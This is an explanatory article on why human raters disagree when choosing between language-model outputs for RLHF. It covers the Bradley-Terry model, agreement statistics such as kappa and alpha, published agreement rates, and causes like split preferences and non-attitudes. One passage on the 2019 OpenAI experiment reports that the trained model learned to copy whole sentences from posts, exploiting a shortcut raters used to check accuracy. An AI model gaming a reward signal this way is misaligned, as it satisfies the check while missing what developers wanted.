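# Rater disagreement in preference labelling: why choices between AI outputs are noisy and how to reduce the noise

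## What is a preference label, and how is agreement between raters measured?

A preference label records which of two or more outputs a person judged better, when a language model wrote them all for the same prompt. A language model is a program that generates text, and it gets most of its ability from learning to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. This training enables it to write many possible outputs for a prompt but gives little indication of which one people would want. Developers therefore pay raters (also called labelers or annotators) to compare outputs, and they adjust the model to produce more of what the raters choose.

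Raters who see the same outputs often choose differently, so a model trained on their choices learns from contradictory data. Reducing this disagreement first requires a way to measure it and some idea of what it consists of.

### From a choice to a trained model

The usual way to train on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied RLHF to the GPT-2 language model in three steps that later systems still follow.

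First, raters compare outputs. Ziegler and colleagues had the model write four outputs for each input, such as four summaries of one article, and workers at the labelling company Scale AI picked the best. The researchers asked for a choice because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Offering four options let workers judge more outputs for each article they read.

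Next, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from the language model, with a new final layer, and trained it so that the outputs raters had picked tended to get the highest numbers.

Finally, the developer uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what the raters saw, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for moving away from the original language model. They maximised r − β log(π/ρ), where r is the reward model's score, π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and the original language model give to the output, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

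Before training a model on comparisons, developers now usually train it to copy good answers that people wrote, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes. They then use comparisons because qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer to copy, and because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

These steps can amplify noise in the labels. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when the penalty is weak, a small difference in score can shift a lot of probability from one output to another. A small error in the reward model may therefore cause a large one in the finished system.

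### The Bradley-Terry model and its extension to more than two outputs

To turn choices into scores, the developer needs a rule that connects the two. For pairs of outputs the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of outputs A and B. The probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

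where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the equivalent form 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), in which only the difference between the scores appears. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so comparisons can show how far apart two outputs are, and never how good either of them is in absolute terms. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

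For a best-of-k choice, where the rater picks one output from k, the sum underneath simply runs over all k outputs:

P(A from k) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + … + exp(r(k)))

This is the softmax formula, which Ziegler and colleagues used with k = 4. If one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the highest-scoring output has a 48% chance of being chosen.

Both formulas follow from the same assumptions about raters. Each output has one true score. The rater perceives that score plus a random amount, drawn separately for each output from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the output with the highest total. With more than two outputs, these assumptions also imply that the odds between any two stay the same whatever other outputs are available, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out as an axiom in 1959. This can fail when some outputs are near-copies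 of each other, as is common when all the candidates come from one model. If raters split evenly between a short summary and a long one, and the developer adds a near-copy of the long one, the formula gives each summary a third of the choices. But raters who like short summaries would presumably still choose the short one, so it would keep half of the choices.

The larger assumption is that all raters share the same score for each output. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth. If 70% of labels favour output A over output B, every rater might choose A seven times in ten, or 70% of raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same score gap, about 0.85, in both cases. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026)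 starts from a more general model in which each rater has their own score for every output, but its reward model still learns from the average across raters, so it cannot distinguish the two cases either. Collecting more pairs does not solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more outputs. It lists cycles as another violation of the Bradley-Terry assumptions, because no set of scores can reproduce a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A.

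### Raw agreement and the chance floor

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs. Measuring it requires sending some items to several raters, which costs money and adds no new comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five raters each.

Even raters with identical standards will agree less than 100% of the time. If two raters each independently choose output A with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is 79% when the outputs' scores differ by two points and 61% when they differ by one. Agreement falls to 50%, the rate for random choices, as the difference approaches zero.

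This floor depends on the number of options. Guessers match half the time on two options and a quarter of the time on four, so a raw figure means little until one knows how many options the raters had. Chance-corrected agreement puts such figures on a common scale by taking the agreement above the floor as a share of the most that was possible:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

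The chance-corrected score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. If chance agreement is taken to be 1/k for k options, raw agreement of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of financial advice from language models, reports this form of the score as prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK).

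### Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

A flat floor is too low when raters favour one answer. Two people who both tend to click on the left-hand output will often match without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, therefore computes chance agreement from how often each rater actually used each answer. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

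| | Rater 2 chose left | Rater 2 chose right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose left | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chose right | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Two raters both choose left on 45 of 100 pairs and both choose right on 25, so their observed agreement is 0.70. Each chooses left 60% of the time. If their choices were independent, both would choose left on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and right on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. Assuming chance agreement of 0.50 would give 0.40 instead.

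Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per item and calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled answers. For the table above, it is also 0.375 because the two raters chose left equally often.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), with a small correction for sample size in the expected term. For the table, alpha is 1 − 0.300/0.482 = 0.378. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters and when raters skip items, which is normal in preference labelling because few raters label every item. It can also count a small disagreement on a rating scale as less serious than a large one. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four raters' answers give an alpha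 of 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale. Two alphas are therefore comparable only if they treat the answers in the same way.

For two-way choices, these measures usually differ little. If developers shuffle which output appears on which side, each side is chosen about half the time, and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement minus one. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), for example, raters agreed on 72.1% of their picks, which gives an estimate of 0.44, close to the reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Papers often describe kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and higher values as "substantial". These adjectives come from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch, who gave no evidence for their cutoffs.

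### When one answer dominates

Kappa can be close to zero even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of whether AI assistants can identify when a user's stored preference applies, provides an example. Two people checked a sample of the test material, including whether the request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. They agreed on 97.75% of the situations, yet kappa was −0.010. They were checking the benchmark's quality rather than choosing between outputs, but kappa is calculated the same way for both tasks.

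Of the 400 situations, one checker rejected three and the other rejected six, and no situation was rejected by both. Two people rejecting situations at random, at those rates, would have agreed 97.77% of the time. The raw agreement was therefore high because both checkers accepted nearly everything, even though they never agreed that a particular request was faulty. A different check on the same situations, of whether the stored preference applied, produced 99.25% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.985. The answers to that check divided about evenly, so chance agreement would have been near 50%.

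This pattern is known as the kappa paradox, which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) credits to Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990. The paper also reports its own case, with exact agreement of 78.6% and a kappa of −0.11. *RupeeBias* leaves out Cohen's kappa because of this paradox and uses the flat floor instead, which would change the PairPref figure to 0.955. The flat floor seems right for judging whether the material as a whole is acceptable, but it is a poor guide when the rare answer is the one that matters, as when raters look for an occasional harmful reply. Kappa is also a shaky estimate with only nine rejections in all, so the counts that Lu and colleagues printed are the most informative part of their results.

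In preference labelling, kappa's sensitivity to how common each answer is mostly affects narrow yes-or-no questions about an output. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, raters answered yes to one such question, about completeness, in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to how common each answer is, was 0.846 on the same answers.

### Random error, ambiguity and split preferences

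None of these measures separates one source of disagreement from another, and at least three different things produce the same mismatch in the data.

Random error is variation from slips or inattention, which would come out differently if the same rater answered again. For example, a rater who skims two long replies late in a shift might choose the one they would have rejected that morning. Asking a rater to judge the same pair twice can detect this. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies to their own earlier queries, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Self-agreement limits how high agreement between raters can be. By the formula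 above, and leaving ties aside, a rater who chooses the reply they usually favour 80% of the time will match themselves 68% of the time, and will match another rater with identical tendencies no more often than that.

A question is ambiguous when it has more than one defensible answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which reply is more "helpful". One rater takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. They may choose different replies even if they agree completely about which is the most informative.

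A split preference is a stable difference in what raters want. For example, two raters may understand the question the same way and read both replies carefully, but one prefers a two-line answer and the other a full explanation. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that individuals frequently differ over length in this way. Asking the two raters again, or asking more precisely, would not change their preferences.

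The three are hard to tell apart in real data. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed comparing agreement between raters with each rater's agreement with themselves. If raters are consistent over time but differ from one another, the cause is probably their point of view. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. The study tried this on four text-classification tasks, with 16 raters who relabelled 50 contested items per task after two weeks. Raters matched themselves 74.2% of the time and one another 66.7% of the time, so differences between people added fairly little to the inconsistency within each person. The scheme failed when two researchers sorted items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, because their categories showed no significant relation to the agreement scores. The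 two researchers also agreed poorly with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47).

The study was small, but Ghafouri and colleagues give a reason to expect problems with any such scheme. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer every time, so ambiguity can look exactly like a firm difference in taste. They also describe raters who have no preference but must choose an answer anyway. Those answers vary on repetition just as slips do, but taking more care would not make them consistent.

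## How often do raters agree?

Published agreement rates for preference labels range from 38% to more than 90%. Differences in the raters' care and training explain some of that variation. Much of the rest comes from how many options the raters had, which outputs they saw, and which votes the researchers removed before calculating the rate.

### The 2019 experiment

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on four tasks and measured rater agreement on two of them. In one, the model continued a book excerpt, and raters picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. In the other, the model summarised Reddit posts, and the instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own.

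The researchers gave Scale AI these short instructions and about 100 worked examples. Scale AI then mixed test comparisons, on which several trusted raters had already agreed, into the work and removed raters who did badly on them.

After data collection, the researchers sampled 100 queries from the 5% that had gone to five raters. All 100 had outputs from the original GPT-2, and two of the paper's authors answered each one. The rates below are the probability that two people picked the same output as the best of four.

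| Between whom | Sentiment | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a rater | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |

(The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters. The table here follows the appendix, which describes the measurement in detail.)

The two authors had designed the tasks and were trying to be consistent, yet they picked different outputs on almost four queries in ten. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a clear right answer, especially when outputs are similar, as they often are when one model writes all four. The hired raters agreed far less often than the two authors did, so some of their disagreement was probably avoidable. It is hard to say how much, because the comparison relies on two people who worked on the same project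 and had presumably discussed what they wanted.

On summaries, raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. The eight-point gap could be chance, given the margins of error, but it is consistent with the researchers' observation that some raters seemed to check mainly whether a summary copied sentences from the post, which is a fast way to make sure that it is accurate. Raters who share a shortcut like this can agree with one another while missing what the developer wanted. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons.

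### Two-way choices from 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's next study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), also used Reddit posts but showed raters two summaries at a time. The researchers also changed how they managed raters. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the researchers calculated agreement only from which summary each person favoured, leaving out comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

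On pairs of summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2) and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4). This difference is within the margin of error, but hired raters no longer lagged behind researchers, as they had by about 20 points in 2019. Across the data used to train the reward model, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Agreement between researchers rose from about 61% to 73%, but people choosing between only two options agree more often by chance, and the chance-corrected scores are nearly the same (0.48 and 0.46).

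*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, covered a much wider range of requests than summarisation, including brainstorming, rewriting and answering questions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. They agreed 72.6% of the time (± 1.5), presumably measured across pairs of outputs within each ranking. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings. A separate group, who had taken no screening test and whose labels did not train the model, agreed 77.3% of the time (± 1.3). The two groups may have judged different outputs, so this is weak evidence against screening. Raters could skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which would have removed some of the comparisons they were most likely to disagree on.

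Anthropic reported the lowest two-way agreement rate of this period. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons.

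Anthropic had largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. Anthropic called the 63% poor compared with OpenAI's figures, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The 63% also measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, so two crowdworkers might have agreed more or less often.

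### Datasets with several votes per pair

Ziegler and Stiennon's teams collected only one label for most comparisons. Some newer datasets have three or more for every pair, so researchers can count how often people split. *Diverging Preferences* did this for two datasets whose makers had previously published only the combined labels:

- **MultiPref** has 10,000 pairs of replies, each with four raters. They could call a tie, or say that one reply was slightly or significantly better.
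- **HelpSteer2**, from the chipmaker Nvidia, has 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters. They scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the analysis treated the higher-scoring reply as the rater's choice.

The analysis counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better, unless every rater either called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this count, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. But severe disagreements, in which each reply had a rater who significantly preferred it, were more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

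The paper also reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This version of Cohen's kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. It is a sensible measure for graded answers, but it does not show how often raters chose the same reply. Two raters who both prefer reply B, one slightly and the other strongly, are at least as far apart on the scale as two raters who slightly prefer different replies.

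HelpSteer2 also shows how much it matters how votes are handled, with published kappas ranging from 0.389 to 0.878. The dataset's original paper, *HelpSteer2* (2024), reports 0.465 for the first round of helpfulness scores and 0.706 after the labelling company had at least two people review each score. The raters also compared the two replies directly, on a six-step scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no tie option. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for these choices. The researchers then kept the three votes closest to each other on every pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average vote rounded to zero, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878.

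A filter that keeps only the three closest votes can hide real disagreement. If five raters answer −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3, it keeps 2, 2 and 3. The pair then enters the dataset as a clear win for the second reply, although two of the five raters thought the first was much better.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered votes in the same way for the larger successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. They attribute this agreement to the filtering and to stricter recruitment and quality control. The kappa covers only the votes kept after filtering, and agreement among all the original votes was surely lower.

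In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) found even higher agreement when they audited HelpSteer3's individual votes. They hid one vote at a time and looked at pairs on which all the remaining raters preferred the same reply. The hidden vote matched theirs 96% of the time when their average preference was weak and 100% when it was stronger. The paper cautions that this is not universal agreement, because it leaves out pairs on which the remaining raters were split.

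The audit had 7,165 usable hidden votes from 2,467 comparisons, with 118 mismatches. Three votes per comparison would produce exactly these numbers if 2,349 comparisons were unanimous and 118 were split two to one. In that case, two raters chose the same reply about 97% of the time. That figure also calls for caution, because Nvidia had collected up to five votes per comparison and the outliers had probably already been removed.

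*SHARD* (2026), a smaller study, used people to check the verdicts of AI judges. Three crowdworkers compared replies to each of 50 prompts and could choose either reply or a tie. Their kappa on helpfulness was 0.48. All three gave different answers only once, which the paper presents as reassuring. But a three-way split requires one vote for each reply and one for a tie, so raters could often pick opposite replies without producing one.

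For *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared pairs under a protocol with four defined axes. They could pick either side or one of two kinds of tie. All three agreed on 70 of 100 items and each gave a different answer on five, so any two people agreed 78% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. The paper concludes that, under its protocol, the question is objectively decidable and not a matter of taste. The protocol may well have helped, but no group judged the same items without it, so its effect can't be separated from that of the items.

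Agreement can also be low when raters score single replies. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well 900 replies supported the user's agency. Alpha between each person's scores and the average of the others' was only 0.320, even though an average is less noisy than one person's scores and so easier to match.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table lists how often raters agree when choosing between outputs. Figures labelled "kappa" are corrected for chance agreement, and percentages are raw agreement unless noted otherwise.

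| Year | Task and source | Options | Ties | Between whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | No tie option | Raters; authors | 38%; 62% |
| 2019 | Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | No tie option | Raters; authors | 46%; 61% |
| 2020 | Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Left out | Raters; researchers; rater and researcher | 72%; 73%; 77% |
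| 2022 | Varied requests (InstructGPT), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 4 to 9, ranked | Not stated with the rate | Training raters; separate raters | 73%; 77% |
| 2022 | Conversations, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2 | Weakest preferences left out of the dataset | Crowdworker and researcher | about 63% |
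| 2024 | MultiPref, *Diverging Preferences* | 2 | Allowed | Raters | Weighted kappa 0.268; 39% of pairs diverge |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2 scores, *Diverging Preferences* | 2, scored separately | Equal scores | Raters | Weighted kappa 0.389; 24% of pairs diverge |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2 direct choices, Wang and colleagues | 2 | No tie option | Raters | Weighted kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
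| 2025 | HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues | 2 | No tie option | Raters | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
| 2026 | Helpfulness, *SHARD* | 2 | Allowed | Crowdworkers | Kappa 0.48 |
| 2026 | Four-axis comparison, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 2 | Two kinds allowed | Raters | Kappa 0.71 |

The raw agreement rates for choices between two outputs, including InstructGPT's rankings, are between 63% and 77%. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports 72.1%, so these figures show no steady improvement since 2020. The studies also differ in too many other ways for the figures to be good evidence of improvement.

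The handling of ties alone can change the agreement rate by 20 points. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. On 60 of them both raters have a preference, and they prefer the same output on 48. On the other 40, at least one rater sees no difference, and on 10 of those both see none. A researcher who leaves out ties will report agreement of 48 out of 60, or 80%. One who counts a tie as a third possible answer will report 58%. If the raters must choose an output, and pick at random when they see no difference, they will agree on about 68% of pairs.

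The choice of pairs affects agreement at least as much. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, agreement ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the raters and the difficulty of the pairs. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) cites agreement above 90% for LLMBar, a benchmark for AI judges. Each LLMBar pair has one output that follows the instruction and one that does not, so its rate can't be used to predict how often people would agree on two acceptable replies from the same model.

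Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time, less often than different InstructGPT raters agreed with each other (73%). Their instructions emphasised overall preference, and they did not have to learn anyone else's standard.

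## Why do careful raters disagree?

Even the two researchers who judged OpenAI's 2019 comparisons often picked different outputs. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this partly to the question raters were asked. A rater may know whether a summary is accurate, repeats itself and covers the important topics. But when every summary has some flaw, picking the best one means deciding which flaw matters least, and careful people can disagree about that.

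### Trade-offs between flaws

Suppose summary A scores 0.6 for accuracy and 1.0 for coverage, while summary B scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.6 for coverage. Two raters accept all four scores. The first gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and coverage a weight of 0.4, so the totals are:

A: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76

B: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84

This rater picks B. The second rater has the opposite weights, gets the opposite totals and picks A. Both saw the same flaws.

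If w is the weight a rater puts on accuracy, B scores higher by 0.4 × (2w − 1), which changes sign at w = 0.5. A rater whose weight drifts from 0.52 in the morning to 0.48 in the afternoon will therefore reverse their choice. When one summary is better on both criteria, every rater picks it regardless of their weights.

Raters can also use the same weights but disagree about whether a gap is big enough to count as a preference. The first rater's totals are only 0.08 apart, and someone else might call that a tie. Six people compared 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and the researchers kept the five who agreed most, with an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the cases where these raters differed, one called a tie and another preferred one answer. When both preferred an answer, they agreed fairly well on which, with an average kappa of 0.68.

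*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers some evidence on how much people differ in the weight they give to each criterion. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. For each pair, they judged which story was more authentic, engaging, empathetic, emotionally provoking and narratively complex, and which they preferred overall. They agreed on overall preference 51.9% of the time, barely above chance. They could not choose a tie, so some of their answers may reflect indifference.

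The researchers then estimated how strongly each quality predicted each student's overall choice. Two students relied mainly on engagement and authenticity, while two others weighed most of the qualities. The researchers concluded that the students applied different but coherent standards.

Different weights can't be the whole explanation, because the students also disagreed about the qualities themselves. They agreed 52.5% of the time on which story was more authentic, and 59.2% of the time on empathy, the quality they agreed on most. For six of the seven students, judgements on at least one quality matched their overall choices well (kappas from 0.47 to 0.83). Random clicking would not produce that, but liking a story might have led a student to judge it more engaging and more authentic. The researchers cite three pairs on which all seven students agreed as a sign that the students could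 recognise a clear difference. This is weak evidence, because seven people tossing coins would be unanimous on about one of the 60 pairs.

Ziegler's team assumed that raters could judge each property of a summary separately. That is plausible for accuracy, which a rater can check against the original post, but less so for a quality like empathy. The stories were also closely matched. In an earlier study, readers judged the same five qualities in a mixture of human stories and output from older, often weaker models. The average of five readers' judgements had a reliability of 0.60 (1 is perfect), compared with about 0.27 for the closely matched pairs.

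### Ten causes in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed account of what raters disagree about. The researchers listed ten causes of disagreement based on 100 diverging pairs from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to the same pair.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
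|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or a set of headings, for a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
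| Complexity | Explanations of Schrödinger's cat for readers with different backgrounds | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One reply lists ways to discipline a pet physically and the other rejects the idea | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One reply says it can't evaluate a garbled sum and the other guesses what the user meant | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One reply helps with a video game about overthrowing the US government and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
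| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | An unsuitable algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause of disagreement. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and that treating them as simple noise is a mistake.

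An underspecified task is a clear case of ambiguity, while the four style-related causes mostly look like split preferences. Disagreements caused by errors are harder to classify, because one rater may have missed the error, or both may have noticed it and only one thought it serious.

The coders agreed moderately well on the causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

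A larger problem is that coders cannot detect a rater's slip by reading the replies. If someone misclicks on a pair with one long reply and one short one, a coder will still notice the difference in length and may record it as the cause of the disagreement. Coding pairs where raters agreed would show whether such differences are less common there, but the paper gives frequencies only for pairs where they disagreed. It also excluded pairs with only slight preferences, which removed many of the cases where random variation is most likely. So although the percentages are good evidence that raters often have reasonable grounds to disagree, they give little reason to think that slips are rare.

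The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Disagreements over safety and over which of two refusals was better were common in MultiPref and absent from HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected by having people provoke harmful replies.

Better-qualified raters still disagree. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of replies, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. They answered on a five-point scale, so in some of these cases they may have disagreed only about how much better one reply was.

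A rater's background explains only some of the disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on disagreement in language tasks. Raters who differ in gender, race or politics often judge hate speech and toxic language differently, but these traits do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging sentiment. A preference for short answers or numbered lists may well also depend more on the individual than on background.

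### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels express no preference, whereas the explanations above assume that each rater has one. They draw on research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Psychologists later found that people also construct preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

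Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for raters who had scored the same or similar material twice. PRISM raters scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms raters scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

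Both rates overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies, and a rater can reasonably score different replies differently. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs combined prompts that the researchers thought deserved different scores.

A stricter search of PRISM, for the same rater scoring the same reply from the same model to the same prompt, left 44 inconsistent cases. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted these cases into four types:

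| Type | Meaning | Example of one rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but must answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what they notice | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeats the prompt | 4 (9%) |
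| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but has not made up their mind | 63 and 85 for a reply that agrees with a political statement | 1 (2%) |

In the most striking case, the researchers could think of no preference that would lead someone to score the same polite greeting at both ends of the scale.

All 44 cases were in the sample because they were inconsistent. The paper does not report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 57% is a share of contradictions and cannot be used to estimate how many labels in general reflect no preference. The labels are also ratings, which may be less stable than choices. A person who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply every time.

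The sorting also involved a good deal of interpretation. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the types are meaningful, but it partly results from their method, because they used the kind of content to help decide the type.

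In the PluriHarms data, one researcher judged that three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, yet 16.7% of ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average score for that pair also fell, from 80 to 65. Either many raters saw a real difference between the two requests, or the change in wording alone lowered the group's scores.

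#### Could it be inattention or ordinary noise?

Inattention could explain these inconsistencies more simply. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear items, and that they vary with the wording and the type of content. This argument is more convincing for the wording test than for the 44 repeats, because the 25 non-attitudes all involved routine social exchanges or factual answers, which give a bored rater little reason to score carefully.

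Evidence from two-way choices gives the reply some support. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements from its main data because of failed attention checks and similar problems. Raters who were retested still failed to repeat about a third of their choices.

Another objection is that a better statistical model could account for these inconsistencies, for example by estimating each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that they would still not clearly separate answers with no preference behind them from constructed preferences. The former contain no information about what the rater values, while the latter contain some, as long as the wording stays the same.

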